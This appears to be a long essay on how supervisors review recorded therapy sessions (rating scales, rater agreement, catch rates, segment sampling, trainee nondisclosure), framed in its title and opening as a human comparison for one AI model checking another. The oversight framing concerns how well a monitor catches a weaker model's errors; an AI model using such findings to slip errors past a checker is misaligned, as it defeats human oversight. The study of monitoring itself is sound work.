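# Reviewing recorded therapy sessions: what supervisors catch that trainees miss, and what this implies for an AI model checking a weaker one

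## How recorded sessions are reviewed and how errors are scored

In recording review, a form of clinical supervision, a trainee therapist records a session with a client, and a supervisor listens to or watches all or part of it and gives feedback. Training programmes in psychology, counselling and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits) use it alongside case discussion, in which the supervisor relies only on the trainee's account. More recently, AI developers have begun using one language model to check the replies of another, often a weaker one. They need to know how many mistakes the checker will catch, and recording review offers a human comparison.

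The trainee is usually a graduate student who sees real clients on placement in a clinic, and the supervisor is a more senior clinician. The American Psychological Association (APA), which accredits doctoral programmes in the United States, defines supervision as a lasting hierarchical relationship with three purposes: improving the trainee's work, monitoring the care that clients receive, and acting as gatekeeper to the profession. Supervisors' seniority varies a good deal. *Section 4*, the practice standards of the US counselling accreditor CACREP, requires a supervisor at the clinic to have a master's degree and two years of relevant experience after it. It also allows doctoral students to supervise if a faculty member supervises them.

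### One cycle, from consent to the next session

Under Royal Holloway's (2025) handbook for clinical psychology trainees who are also qualifying in CBT, the trainee and supervisor agree at the start of a placement how the trainee will record sessions, obtain clients' consent and transfer the files securely. In the trial described in *Increasing access to CBT for psychosis patients*, therapists ask each client for consent again, aloud, at the start of every session. Patients could join the trial reported in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* without agreeing to be taped. Reviewers never hear sessions with clients who refuse, and those clients may not be typical.

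Muse and McManus (2013) point out in *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy* that therapists often choose which of their sessions are reviewed. They may submit their best session or a session with their most suitable client. Researchers avoid this by selecting sessions at random, one in ten in the psychosis trial and one in five in the delusions trial.

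The supervisor then listens to the recording, either alone beforehand or together with the trainee. At Royal Holloway, the supervisor writes comments and fills in a rating scale such as the CTS-R. This is a revised version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS), which is widely used to score competence in cognitive therapy from a recording. The trainee sends the comments and ratings to the college, where staff re-check at least a tenth of the recordings and the supervisors' feedback on them.

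Suppose the supervisor hears the trainee spend fifteen minutes deciding with the client what the session will cover, which should take five. The supervisor and trainee might rehearse a quicker version in a role-play. The trainee then tries it with the client the following week, and the supervisor listens to that recording to hear whether the advice worked.

The national curriculum for CBT training in the English health service bars course staff from previewing recordings that count towards a final mark (Health Education England, 2022). This is presumably so that tutors cannot help a trainee pick the recording most likely to pass.

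### What accrediting bodies require

Accreditors require someone to observe the trainee at work, but they don't require much observation. APA requires each evaluation of a trainee's placement to be based partly on direct observation, live or recorded, at least once per evaluation period. The programme must meet this requirement even if a clinic bans recording and live observation. The observer must be competent both in supervising and in the activity being supervised. CACREP calls for supervision to include recordings, live supervision or both, but doesn't set a number. MPCAC, another US accreditor, similarly states in its *Clarification of Standards Document* (2025) that evaluation "regularly includes" observation or review of recordings, with feedback.

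British rules for CBT are more specific. The *Minimum Training Standards* of the BABCP, which accredits CBT therapists in the UK, call for some "intensive, close supervision" using live, audio or video material. As Royal Holloway applies the rules, a trainee completes at least 200 hours of supervised practice, logs eight training cases in brief outline, and writes up four cases as detailed case studies. For three of the eight logged cases, a supervisor must rate one complete session from the middle of therapy and give it a passing score. The trainee must also bring live material to supervision twenty times, though a short extract is enough, and two extracts in one meeting count twice. The required scoring of complete sessions therefore covers about three hours of therapy in 200, though a conscientious supervisor may hear far more.

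### Kinds of error

A clinically misaligned move is something a therapist says, does or omits that works against the client's needs, the treatment plan or professional ethics. Some of these moves are easier to hear than others, as a few made-up exchanges show.

A reviewer who does not have the list of required steps in mind could listen to a whole session without noticing that the therapist left one out. For example, a client in CBT for depression arrives with the activity diary that her therapist set her last week. "I filled it in, most days anyway," she says. "Good for you," says the therapist. "Now, you mentioned your sister." Every remark is harmless, but the therapist never goes back to review the diary, which is a required step.

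A therapist can also use the right technique badly. A man says, "If I speak up in meetings, people will think I'm an idiot." His therapist replies, "But you've had two promotions, so that can't be true, can it?" CBT does call for examining the evidence behind a belief, but here the therapist has done the examining himself and left the client to give in or argue. A technique can be badly timed, too. According to the rating manual in Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), another name for the CTS, behavioural goals are usually more useful than purely cognitive ones early in treatment and with severely depressed clients, so even a well-phrased question about beliefs may come too soon.

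Therapists also miss signals from clients. For example, when asked about her husband's temper, a woman says flatly, "It's fine. I'm used to it." The therapist says, "Glad that's settled down," and changes the subject to her sleep. Much of the signal is in her tone of voice, which a transcript wouldn't capture.

The hardest error to recognise may be an ethical breach that sounds caring. Suppose a client says she has nobody to talk to at weekends, and the therapist replies, "You've got me. Here's my own number. Ring any time, and let's keep it between us, because the clinic would only fuss." The client may feel looked after, but the therapist has offered her a relationship outside the treatment and asked her to hide it from the people whose job is to protect her.

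### Adherence, competence and the Cognitive Therapy Scale

Researchers assess a therapist's performance on adherence and competence. Adherence is how far the therapist did what the treatment prescribes and avoided what it rules out. Competence is how well and how appropriately the therapist did it. The forgotten diary is a failure of adherence, and the argument about promotions is mostly a failure of competence. Muse and McManus explain that neither is enough alone, because a therapist can deliver techniques from another treatment with great skill or follow a CBT manual rigidly with no skill.

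The CTS has eleven items, each scored from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. Six cover general skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and pacing the session. The other five cover skills specific to CBT, including homework and "guided discovery", which means asking questions that help clients reach their own conclusions. Every even-numbered score has a written description. On guided discovery, for example, a therapist who relies mainly on debate, persuasion or lecturing gets 0, and one who relies too heavily on persuasion but stays supportive gets 2.

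Three of the four errors above have an obvious place on this sheet. The diary falls under homework, the argument under guided discovery, and the flat "It's fine" under understanding, where a therapist who repeatedly fails to respond to subtle communication scores 2. The private phone number has no obvious place because none of the eleven items is about ethics. The closest is the item on interpersonal effectiveness, which mentions "professionalism" alongside warmth and concern. A rater working quickly could give that therapist a good mark. Muse and McManus also leave ethical practice out of their review, though they grant that it is an important part of competence.

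Researchers commonly treat a total CTS score above 39 as competent, but that figure is one standard deviation below the average for one group of CBT therapists, and Muse and McManus call it somewhat arbitrary. On the CTS-R, which has twelve items and a maximum score of 72, a trainee at Royal Holloway passes with 36. The college sets no minimum for any single item, so a trainee could score 0 on one skill and still pass. That may be reasonable for certifying a therapist, but a pass does not show whether the session contained a serious mistake.

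The scale's creators, Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, saw the "halo effect" as the worst problem with ratings: a rater who likes a therapist marks every item high, and a rater who dislikes the session marks every item low. They also found raters ignoring the written descriptions and using their own meanings for the numbers, so that a generous rater gave a 5 to a therapist who had merely "tried hard". They suggested that raters list good and bad observations while listening, instead of forming one overall impression. This list is also the only part of the procedure that would record particular errors.

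### Agreement between raters

To check whether a score is reliable, researchers usually have a second person score the same session. This is often an independent rater, someone outside the supervisory relationship who scores recordings on a fixed scale. In the delusions trial, the raters had ten hours of training. The usual measure of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect.

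Raters can agree in more than one way, however. *Development of Two-Dimensional Classroom Discourse Analysis Tool (CDAT)*, a study of science lessons, distinguishes raters who rank performances in the same order from raters who give the same performance the same score. In a small example of how much the two can differ, an independent rater and a supervisor score three sessions on a scale of 0 to 6, with a pass mark of 3.5.

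| Session | Independent rater | Supervisor | Rater's verdict | Supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| B | 3 | 5 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 4 | 6 | Pass | Pass |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores is 1, because the supervisor's score goes up by one point whenever the rater's does. The absolute-agreement form of the ICC, however, divides the variance between sessions by the sum of that variance, the variance between raters, and the residual variance. The sessions' average scores across the two people are 3, 4 and 5, which have a variance of 1. The two people's own averages are 3 and 5, which have a variance of 2. The residual variance is 0 because the gap is always two points. The ICC for a single rater is therefore 1 / (1 + 2 + 0), or 0.33.

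The two-point gap is leniency, a rater's tendency to score higher than other raters. Because of it, the supervisor passes two sessions that the independent rater fails. Since leniency is relative, the scores don't show which rater is right. This matters in practice because supervisors have scored higher than independent judges in at least one real comparison.

An ICC also depends on how many raters' scores are averaged. Averaging the two people's scores in the example would halve the effect of the gap between them and raise the ICC to 0.5. In *Assessing mentalization in practice*, a study of a rating scale for another talking therapy, the averaged scores of three raters had ICCs from .84 to .95 across the areas rated. The lowest ICC for a single rater was .64. Supervisors generally work alone, so the single-rater ICCs apply to them.

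Agreement between raters on the CTS itself varies widely across studies. Muse and McManus found ICCs for the total score as low as .01 to .08 in one study and as high as .83 to .94 in others. They attribute the differences partly to the number of raters and to their training and expertise. Raters agree less on single items than on totals, and Young and Beck list "understanding" among the hardest items to agree on. Even trained raters may therefore well disagree about whether a therapist missed a signal.

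### Why catching errors is seldom measured

Two figures, separate from agreement on scores, describe how well a reviewer notices mistakes. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound moves that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose a therapist makes 100 moves in a session, and 10 of them are errors. A reviewer who flags 6 of the 10 errors and 9 of the 90 sound moves has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, but 9 of the 15 flags are wrong. When errors are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most of the criticism a trainee receives is mistaken.

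The same figures can be calculated for whole sessions. If the independent rater in the table is right, the supervisor reviewed two failing sessions and flagged neither, so the catch rate is zero even though the correlation is 1.

Published studies report agreement between raters far more often than catch rates, for practical reasons. Calculating an ICC takes only two raters and a scale. A catch rate also requires an answer key, so either experts must go through the session move by move and decide what was an error, or someone must script a session with planted errors. Many of these studies also come from treatment trials, where researchers want to know whether the therapists delivered CBT, and a total score is good enough for that. In ordinary training, supervisors and trainers use structured instruments such as these scales only occasionally, according to *Strengthening competence of therapists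 in training* (2019).

Some errors are also hard to score because they are rare. *Treatment fidelity of brief motivational interviewing and health education* concerns a trial of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Counsellors using this style are supposed to avoid confrontation and unrequested advice. The researchers left both out of their results because they occurred so seldom. This makes statistical sense, since a behaviour absent from nearly every session leaves almost no variance for calculating an ICC, but it also hides these errors from readers.

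Some researchers count wrong moves. In *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, coders tallied each time a nurse gave advice without permission, confronted a patient or issued an order. But they counted per session, and checked the coding with intraclass correlations (ICCs) on 14 recordings. Two coders who each find three wrong moves in a session agree perfectly on the count, even if they marked none of the same moments.

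### Watching part of a session

Supervisors review only a segment mainly to save time. The studies that Muse and McManus collected suggest that judging one therapist reliably takes between 15 and 30 sessions. Even the least time-consuming version they cite takes an assessor 30 hours per therapist, which is more than training clinics can spare. If ratings of segments nearly matched ratings of whole sessions, a supervisor could sample many more sessions.

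Raters seem able to give a session an overall score after reviewing only a segment of it. In *Assessment of adherence and competence in cognitive therapy* (Weck, Bohn and colleagues, 2011), four raters judged 34 sessions. Overall ratings based on the middle segment alone reached an ICC of .81 for adherence and .71 for competence, comparable with ratings of entire sessions, and they correlated with client outcomes (.55 and .45). Ratings of specific aspects were more reliable when based on the whole session, and Muse and McManus note that some could not be made from a segment. The opening segment did not include the therapist setting homework, and the middle and closing segments did not include the agenda or the review of last week's homework.

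Stargell (2015), in *An Empirical Method for Spot-Checking Supervision Videotapes*, recommends reviewing four five-minute segments of a session, at minutes 0–5, 15–20, 30–35 and 40–45. The evidence for this is limited. Two raters scored the counsellor's and client's nonverbal behaviour in 15 videos, one watching whole sessions and the other only the four segments. The average scores were 85.5 for whole sessions and 84.5 for segments, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, similar averages don't show that the raters agreed on individual sessions, because large disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. Stargell also cautions that nonverbal behaviour may be steadier than other counselling skills.

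Neither study tested whether a reviewer who watches only segments catches particular errors. Twenty minutes is 40% of a fifty-minute session, so if a brief error is equally likely to occur at any point, a reviewer who notices every error on screen will catch only 40% of such errors. Omissions are harder to catch, because a supervisor who has watched Stargell's four segments cannot tell whether the therapist set the homework at minute 48.

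## Four views of what recording review is for

Clinicians disagree about the purpose of reviewing recordings, and so about whether a supervisor needs to hear minute 48. Some want the supervisor to hear what the trainee failed to notice. Others expect more from a frank discussion of the case and worry that a recorder gets in the way. Some would rather have an outsider judge the session, since supervisors have a stake in their own trainees. Many experienced therapists believe that judging a session takes clinical skill that no checklist can supply. Few people hold only one of these views.

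### Hearing what the trainee did not notice

A client might say flatly about her husband's temper, "It's fine. I'm used to it." A therapist who hears this as good news will tell the supervisor that things at home have settled down. The therapist is being honest, so a more trusting relationship with the supervisor would not reveal the mistake, and someone else has to hear the client's voice to catch it.

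Draft guidelines for the United States and Canada recommended that supervisors personally observe at least one session, live or on video. California's psychology board wanted to allow alternatives, including process notes, which are the trainee's own written account of a session. Johnson (2015), in *Discussion and Consideration of Comments to the Draft Supervision Guidelines*, recorded a response from Carol Falender, a psychologist who has co-written several books on supervision. She said that process notes depend completely on the trainee, who may not be able to tell important moments from unimportant ones, but she approved of giving supervisors more options.

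Falender belongs to the school of competency-based supervision, which divides a therapist's work into specific skills and assesses each one. In *Clinical Supervision*, a talk for supervisors, Falender (2011) argued that feedback has to address a particular piece of performance, so "It's a great job; keep up the good work" doesn't count. The supervisor therefore needs to watch or listen to sessions at intervals, or sit in as co-therapist. A therapist who took part in *Effects of adding video feedback to emotionally focused therapy supervision* asked how a basketball coach could teach a player without watching them play.

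APA's *Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (2014) call live observation or review of recordings "the preferred procedure". APA distrusts trainees' own reports because memory is limited and trainees protect themselves by leaving out errors. It also advises supervisors to choose some of the sessions themselves. None of this is required. The revision APA approved in August 2025 is still competency-based.

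Haggerty and Hilsenroth (2011), in *The Use of Video in Psychotherapy Supervision*, use memory research to argue that supervision based only on second-hand reports has the same limits as the memories behind those reports. They prefer video to audio because audio often misses the client's and therapist's nonverbal behavior. They extend their argument to psychodynamic and psychoanalytic training, so the preference for video isn't limited to CBT supervisors.

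A trainee may also remember a session well but be unable to describe it. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* starts from the premise that a supervisor can use therapists' reports to monitor them only if the therapists recognise the techniques they are using and describe them accurately. This is harder in family therapy, where the therapist responds to several people at once.

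Describing therapy and doing it are also different skills. Muse and McManus (2016), in *Expert Insight into the Assessment of Competence in Cognitive behavioural Therapy*, interviewed 19 British CBT experts about how they judge competence. One had met therapists who talk "beautifully and persuasively" but are not that good in sessions, and others who struggle to explain CBT but do it well. A supervisor who relied on discussion would misjudge both.

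Yet these same experts typically relied on case discussion alone when judging their own supervisees. *Video feedback in CBT supervision* (2016) likewise describes continued under-use of video despite an expert consensus in favour of direct observation.

### Understanding the case and speaking freely

The best arguments for case discussion come from psychodynamic therapy, which works with feelings and conflicts that a client may not be aware of. Recordings capture very little of what its trainees learn from supervisors. According to McWilliams in *Individual Supervision and Consultation*, they learn to explain what drives each client, and also to notice their own associations during a session, discover their blind spots and adapt their personalities to the work.

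Suppose the supervisor listens to the session about the husband's temper and hears the therapist change the subject to sleep. The supervisor can't tell from the recording that the therapist grew up with a violent father and wanted to get away from the topic. Only the therapist can explain that, and probably only to a trusted supervisor. If it never comes up, the therapist may learn to respond to this client's tone of voice but still steer the next client away from talking about violence. Without the recording, though, the supervisor might never have known to ask about the change of subject.

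Some supervision has little to do with errors. Watkins (2013), in *Being and Becoming a Psychotherapy Supervisor*, returns to three difficulties that the psychiatrist Richard Chessick identified in beginning therapists more than forty years earlier. Beginners are anxious about learning to think psychologically, have yet to form an identity as therapists, and are not yet convinced that therapy is meaningful. A trainee could correct every fault on a scoring sheet and still have all three difficulties.

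Supporters of case discussion also fear that recording does damage. Betcher and Zinberg (1988), in *Supervision and privacy in psychotherapy training*, consider how audiovisual devices intrude on the privacy of the therapist and the therapy. They apply the same concern to supervision that explores countertransference, the therapist's emotional reactions to the client. Supervision can therefore intrude without a recorder, and a supervisor who asks about the violent father arguably intrudes more than one who plays back a tape.

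Psychoanalysts are usually uncomfortable videotaping their own sessions, even with the patient's consent, according to the American Psychoanalytic Association's *Helping Professionals Understand Childhood*. Town and colleagues (2012) give a theoretical reason for this unease: research procedures may disturb the feelings that patient and therapist have towards each other, which are the material of the treatment. The patient might then become more resistant and progress more slowly. But Town and colleagues add that the available data did not show treatment manuals and checks on therapists regularly doing such harm, and that several psychodynamic clinicians had recently written in favour of recording.

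The relationship between supervisor and trainee may suffer too. Paton (2015), writing about video in counselling, quotes a warning that feedback of this kind could cause a crisis, for instance if a supervisor felt ashamed of a response and stopped attending to what the supervisee needed. According to the same passage, mature practitioners who work well together would probably face little risk. That is less reassuring for training clinics, where the trainee is a beginner.

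I find the practical version of this worry more persuasive than the theoretical one.

 

A supervisor hears only a small part of a trainee's work and mostly depends on what the trainee chooses to bring up about the rest. The APA states that trainees disclose more about their clients when the supervisory relationship is strong. If recording makes trainees guarded, the supervisor could learn more about the few recorded sessions but less about the many others.

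Some practices try to get the benefits of both. In the training that APsA describes, students and faculty discuss a written text first and watch a video a week later. Muse and McManus's experts suggested recording sessions routinely, so that trainees get used to it and feel less anxious.

### Giving the judging to an outsider

Supervisors teach the people they assess, and they have to go on working with them after a bad mark. One expert Muse and McManus interviewed warned that supervisors might be "marking either out of sympathy or hostility" instead of judging what happened in the session. Some of the experts thought nothing could fully remove this bias and recommended independent assessors. Others thought it was enough for an independent assessor to check the supervisor's marks, as staff do at Royal Holloway.

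A supervisor may also hear an error and say nothing. Falender describes supervisors who worry about a trainee, talk to colleagues and lose sleep, but never tell the trainee. In terms of catch rates, these supervisors have noticed the error but not flagged it. An outside rater who never meets the trainee has less reason to hold back.

Gonsalvez and Crowe (2014), in *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision*, describe a paradox in how supervisors assess trainees. Supervisors see trainees at work on placement, so they are in the best position to assess skills, attitudes and relationships, yet research in several professions points to systematic problems with supervisors' ratings.

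Researchers sometimes use both supervisors and raters to judge treatment. In the protocol for *A pragmatic randomised controlled trial assessing the non-inferiority of counselling for depression*, which compares counselling with CBT, supervisors fill in a four-item form at sessions 2, 6 and 12, so the researchers have some information about every patient's treatment. Raters also score audiotapes on longer scales, such as the CTS-R for CBT.

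However, outsiders lack context. A question that sounds clumsy in session nine may refer to something important from session three. Muse and McManus's experts therefore wanted raters to know the session number, the client's problem and goals, and the therapist's explanation of the case. They also warned that "some patients will make stars of us all". A rater who hears one session with an easy client may give the therapist credit for the client's cooperation. Hearing several sessions with different clients would reduce this risk.

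Using an independent judge also removes only the bias that comes from the relationship. Two outsiders who took the same training course may share a mistaken idea of good therapy, and their close agreement would not expose it. The experts' compromise was to have an outsider decide whether someone qualifies, and a supervisor, who knows the trainee and the wider case, give feedback to help the trainee improve.

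### Judging therapy as a clinical skill

The experts in Muse and McManus's interviews had practised CBT for 13 to 34 years, and most were clinical psychologists. They feared that assessors who concentrate on techniques would reward "CBT technicians", who work through the prescribed activities without knowing why. In their view, a competent therapist also builds a good relationship with the client, chooses techniques based on theory and research, and adapts to the individual. One expert listed these requirements and said "that's not enough" after nearly every one.

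For example, two therapists might each ask a client who dreads speaking up in meetings to test his belief by making one comment at the next meeting. This could be a well-judged experiment for one client but careless for another whose manager really does ridicule people. The therapists' words might be almost identical, and a rater with a checklist would tick the same box for both. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to understand the case and what else the therapist could have done.

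Experts often can't fully explain how they recognise skilled behaviour. One said, "I know it when I see it." Another described having to think hard about why they liked even a very short snippet of a session. The assessor has to recognise skilled behaviour, describe it, and then choose words that will help the trainee behave differently. The experts thought giving this kind of feedback takes particularly high skill, more than filling in a score.

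They also saw how a scale can distort training. Rating scales had helped them specify the skills they were looking for, but many people had come to equate a good score on the CTS or CTS-R with competence. Some students cared more about the score than the session, and asked their teachers how to pass. One trainer answered, "If you do therapy you'll pass the test." That is true only if the scale measures good therapy, and another expert called the CTS-R and its predecessor "a bit of a wobbly instrument".

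Some participants did not think the assessor must be an expert. One thought that "someone intelligent, conscientious but not necessarily a therapist" could do it with proper training and a scale that described the expected behaviour clearly enough. Another distinguished adherence from competence, saying that a fairly junior person could probably tell whether a therapist used a technique, but might not be able to tell how well. On that view, a novice could catch the forgotten activity diary, but it would take a more experienced listener to assess the therapist who argued with his client about promotions.

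There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about the case for expertise. Experts have an interest in concluding that the work needs experts. They also disagree about what good CBT looks like, especially with clients who have several problems or fit no clear diagnosis. One said there are "lots of different ways to get to the top of the mountain". If experts judge by impressions they can't spell out, and those impressions differ, a trainee can't tell which expert is right. A scale's standards are at least public, so people can argue about them.

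### What would count as success

One way to settle the dispute is to compare how well clients recover under each form of supervision. Supervision researchers call this the "acid test". *Beyond the "Acid Test"* (Milne, 2014) argues that it should not be the only test, or automatically the most important one.

He argues in part that supervision has several legitimate aims. Protecting clients from harm comes before making treatment more effective. Supervision should also improve the therapist's work with future clients, which a study of current clients would not measure. Researchers also disagree about which improvement in clients to measure, since symptoms, daily functioning and quality of life can change separately.

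Milne's other objection concerns cause and effect. Many supervisors have had no training in supervision, so a study may find no benefit simply because the supervision was poor. If clients do improve, the result alone doesn't reveal what helped them. Milne proposes checking a series of steps, adapted from a framework for testing whether researchers delivered a treatment as planned. The forgotten diary shows how they fit together:

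1. **Design:** the programme decides that supervisors should listen to recordings and give specific feedback.
2. **Training:** the supervisor learns to do this competently.
3. **Delivery:** the supervisor hears that the therapist skipped the diary and brings it up.
4. **Receipt:** the therapist understands the point and reviews a diary properly in a role-play.
5. **Enactment:** the therapist reviews the real client's diary the following week.
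6. **Effects:** the client's depression improves.

If the client does not improve, researchers can look for the step that failed. The supervisor may never have noticed that the therapist forgot to review the diary, or the therapist may have reviewed it perfectly in role-play but forgotten it again with the client.

Milne doesn't want to drop client outcomes, and he admits that his framework may be cumbersome and leans on analogies with other fields. He says less about the risk that researchers will stop at the early steps, such as a better score or a more confident trainee, because these are easier to measure than the last one. If therapists learn to do whatever raises their scores, as Muse and McManus's experts feared, the early results could look excellent while clients gain nothing. Client outcomes may reveal little about why supervision works, but measuring them is still the best way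 to check whether higher scores mean better care.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- **What do trainees withhold, forget or fail to notice?** Case discussion can work well if trainees report the important moments, or if a good supervisor can draw them out. It cannot recover a moment that the trainee never registered.
- **How accurately do supervisors judge the sessions they hear?** Clinics have little reason to pay for outside raters if supervisors are accurate. Large or unpredictable errors would strengthen the case for them.
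- **Must the reviewer be more skilled than the trainee?** Comparisons of novice and expert raters can test whether a clear scale makes up for a lack of clinical experience, and for which kinds of error.
- **Does reviewing recordings improve therapy?** Trials that compare consultation with and without audio come closest to testing this, provided that researchers look at clients as well as at therapists' scores.

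## What trainees withhold, forget and fail to notice

An error can be missing from a trainee's account because the trainee withheld it, forgot it or never noticed it. A therapist who gave a client his private phone number knows that he did it, and may well keep it from the supervisor. Another trainee may remember that a client became upset but forget the question that upset her. A therapist who took a client's "It's fine. I'm used to it" as good news didn't notice that he had misunderstood her.

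Trainees may withhold an error, forget it or never notice it, and researchers need different evidence for each. They can study withholding by asking trainees in confidence, and forgetting by comparing trainees' accounts with recordings. To find unnoticed errors, they compare therapists' ratings of their own sessions with an independent rater's. The results of this last method are the hardest to interpret, because a therapist who rates a session highly may believe the rating or may just want to look good.

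Many supervisors have little information beyond the trainee's account. *Understanding Supervisee Nondisclosures in Supervision with Videorecording Review* (Foskett, 2018) cites a survey of 71 trainees who had been seeing clients under supervision for about a year. Around 60% had never watched a recording of their own work during supervision, and for 74% supervision consisted mainly of case management.

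### What trainees keep to themselves

Most trainees withhold something from their supervisors. Foskett describes a 1996 survey by Ladany and colleagues in which 97.2% of 108 trainees reported doing so. Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked 204 trainees about a single supervision session, and 84.3% said they had withheld something in it. Cook, Welfare and Romero asked trainee counsellors only about times when they had decided not to share something they thought was significant, and 60% of the 110 who answered gave an example.

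The researchers excluded another 42 trainees in that study who left the questions blank. Some may have done so to avoid revealing what they had withheld. The true figure would be 43% if none of the 42 had anything to report and 71% if all of them were hiding something.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often trainees conceal errors, because much of what they withhold has nothing to do with clients. The most common secret in both Ladany's survey and Cook, Welfare and Romero's was a negative reaction to the supervisor, which made up 18 of the 66 examples in the latter. Another 16 were general observations about clients, and 15 were clinical mistakes, so about one trainee in seven described hiding a mistake. Each answer counted as only one type of secret, so more trainees may have hidden a mistake at some point.

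The mistakes described in *TPC Journal V8, Issue 2* varied in seriousness. One trainee had fallen behind on case notes and caught up quickly, while others had failed to assess whether a client was at risk. A supervisor doesn't need to hear about the late notes but should hear about a missed risk assessment, because the supervisor may be the only other person who can correct it.

Trainees' most common reason for keeping quiet was to make a good impression. They also kept quiet because of embarrassment or other bad feelings, or because they thought the supervisor was incompetent. Eight of the 66 thought the matter was unimportant, which was also a leading reason in Ladany's survey. In these cases, withholding is hard to separate from not noticing. A trainee who decides that a client's odd remark isn't worth mentioning has noticed the remark but may have missed what it meant, and a promise of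 confidentiality wouldn't lead the trainee to mention it.

Some trainees go beyond withholding information and mislead their supervisors. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites a 1996 survey by Yourman and Farber in which 47% of trainees admitted that, with moderate to high frequency, they told supervisors what the supervisors wanted to hear. Foskett summarises an older study of 158 doctoral students. Among those who had concealed a conflict with their supervisor, a third had been selective in what they reported, and a quarter had pretended to follow the supervisor's advice while doing something else. A supervisor who relies on case discussion would have trouble telling that last group from trainees who took the advice.

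### Silence in good relationships

Trainees disclose more when they get on well with their supervisors. But *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision* (Hess, Knox and colleagues, 2008), based on interviews with 14 interns in the last months of their doctoral training, found that some withhold things even from supervisors they trust. The researchers had asked for people willing to describe a significant incident they had kept from a supervisor, so the study shows what such incidents look like but not how common they are.

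Eight of the interns had good relationships with their supervisors and six had bad ones. Interns in bad relationships typically hid their problems with the supervisor, while those in good relationships typically hid clinical matters, including their feelings about clients and mistakes they thought they had made. Both groups feared a poor evaluation. Most interns also felt that keeping quiet had harmed their work with clients, for example by making them more anxious and less attentive.

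One intern called his supervisor one of the best he'd ever had, but never told the supervisor how much he liked a particular client. He wished he and the client could be friends outside therapy, and feared the supervisor would conclude he had "boundary problems". He thought it would have been easier to speak up if the supervisor had asked, but supervisors can't easily ask about something they don't know about. The client had also talked about wanting a friendship, and hearing that on a recording might have given the supervisor a reason to raise the subject.

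Interns who had bad relationships with their supervisors typically said that nothing would have helped them disclose, or that they didn't know what would. A recording might be the only way their supervisors would learn of a clinical problem, though it could also make a tense relationship worse.

### What stays unsaid while the video plays

To test how much a recording helps, Foskett studied three master's students who met with their supervisors to review videos of their counselling sessions. She filmed these supervision meetings, then watched each film with the student, who paused to recall thoughts they had not voiced. This technique, called interpersonal process recall, relies less on memory than a survey asking people to think back over a year.

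Much of what the students had left unsaid was harmless or even pleasant, such as pride in a session that went well. Some of it mattered more. One student, Pat, was anxious about admitting to having no goal and wanted to avoid getting stuck on the subject. Another, Morgan, had noticed that a client seemed too ready to agree, but judged the point too small to interrupt for. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

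Alex, the third student, had known the client before therapy began. While the two watched the video, the supervisor remarked on how comfortable the client seemed with Alex. Alex wondered whether to mention the earlier acquaintance but said nothing. The supervisor could see the ease between them but could not have learned from the video, however carefully they watched it, that the two already knew each other, which might explain the ease and might also raise an ethical question.

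These were three volunteers, and two of them told Foskett unprompted that they got on well with their supervisors. Trainees who get on less well with theirs might hold back more.

### What drops out of an honest account

Foskett's students also had trouble remembering. When the supervisor asked Pat what stood out from the session, Pat found the memory "quite fuzzy", and glancing at the session notes didn't help. Morgan, trying to recall something about a client, wondered, "Am I just making this up?" Morgan could have settled this by replaying the video, but thought that would be awkward and carried on.

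Gardner, White and colleagues, who studied how accurately counsellors recall what happens in counselling, remarked that other researchers and clinicians had largely overlooked counsellors' recall of details from the client's story. They were interested partly because a counsellor who remembers such details may seem more credible to the client. Supervision also depends on therapists recalling what they themselves said, because the supervisor needs to know it.

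Some of the clearest figures come from outside therapy. *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared audiotapes of 20 interviews with children who may have been abused against the notes investigators took at the time. The notes were supposed to be word for word, but they left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said. They also linked only 44% of the children's details to the right kind of prompt from the interviewer.

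The interviewers left more of their own words out of their notes than of the children's. This is understandable, since their job was to find out what had happened to the child. Therapists also listen for what the client says, and if their notes have the same bias, they will be weakest on what the therapist said, which is what a supervisor is trying to assess.

Suppose a trainee reports, "I checked whether she felt safe at home, and she said she did." On the recording, the trainee says, "And you feel safe at home, don't you?" and the client says, "I suppose." The trainee's account is sincere and roughly true, but the question pushed the client towards yes. A supervisor who heard only the summary would probably conclude that she was safe.

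An investigator may be writing for a court and has reason to take full notes, whereas a therapist who took notes throughout a session would irritate most clients. Trainees who write up a session from memory seem unlikely to preserve more of the exact wording than investigators who took notes during the interview. But trainees may still remember the overall course of a session well enough to discuss the case usefully.

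Forgetting also distorts the research on withholding. In several of the surveys that Foskett reviews, trainees had to recall what they had concealed over periods of up to a year. They could list only the secrets they still remembered, and they had probably forgotten the minor ones.

### How well therapists judge their own sessions

Foskett's study also describes a small mistake that the trainee, Alex, didn't notice. Alex had told a client how often to practise something instead of letting the client decide, and recognised the mistake only once the supervisor pointed it out. "I didn't even catch myself when I was doing it," Alex said. Alex already knew the principle, so more teaching about goals wouldn't have helped as much as having someone point out the mistake.

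In *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022) followed 134 staff at a Swedish agency that cares for troubled young people and adults with drug or alcohol problems. The staff, all trained in motivational interviewing, recorded 20-minute sessions, some with a colleague in place of a client, at the start of the study and after six and twelve months. After each recording, they filled in a questionnaire about their own performance. Coders with 120 hours of training then scored the same recordings.

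The two sets of scores showed little correlation. For empathy, the correlation at the start was 0.00 in one group of staff and −0.01 in the other. In the group that received individual supervision by telephone, all 27 correlations (nine skills at three points in time) fell between −0.32 and 0.29.

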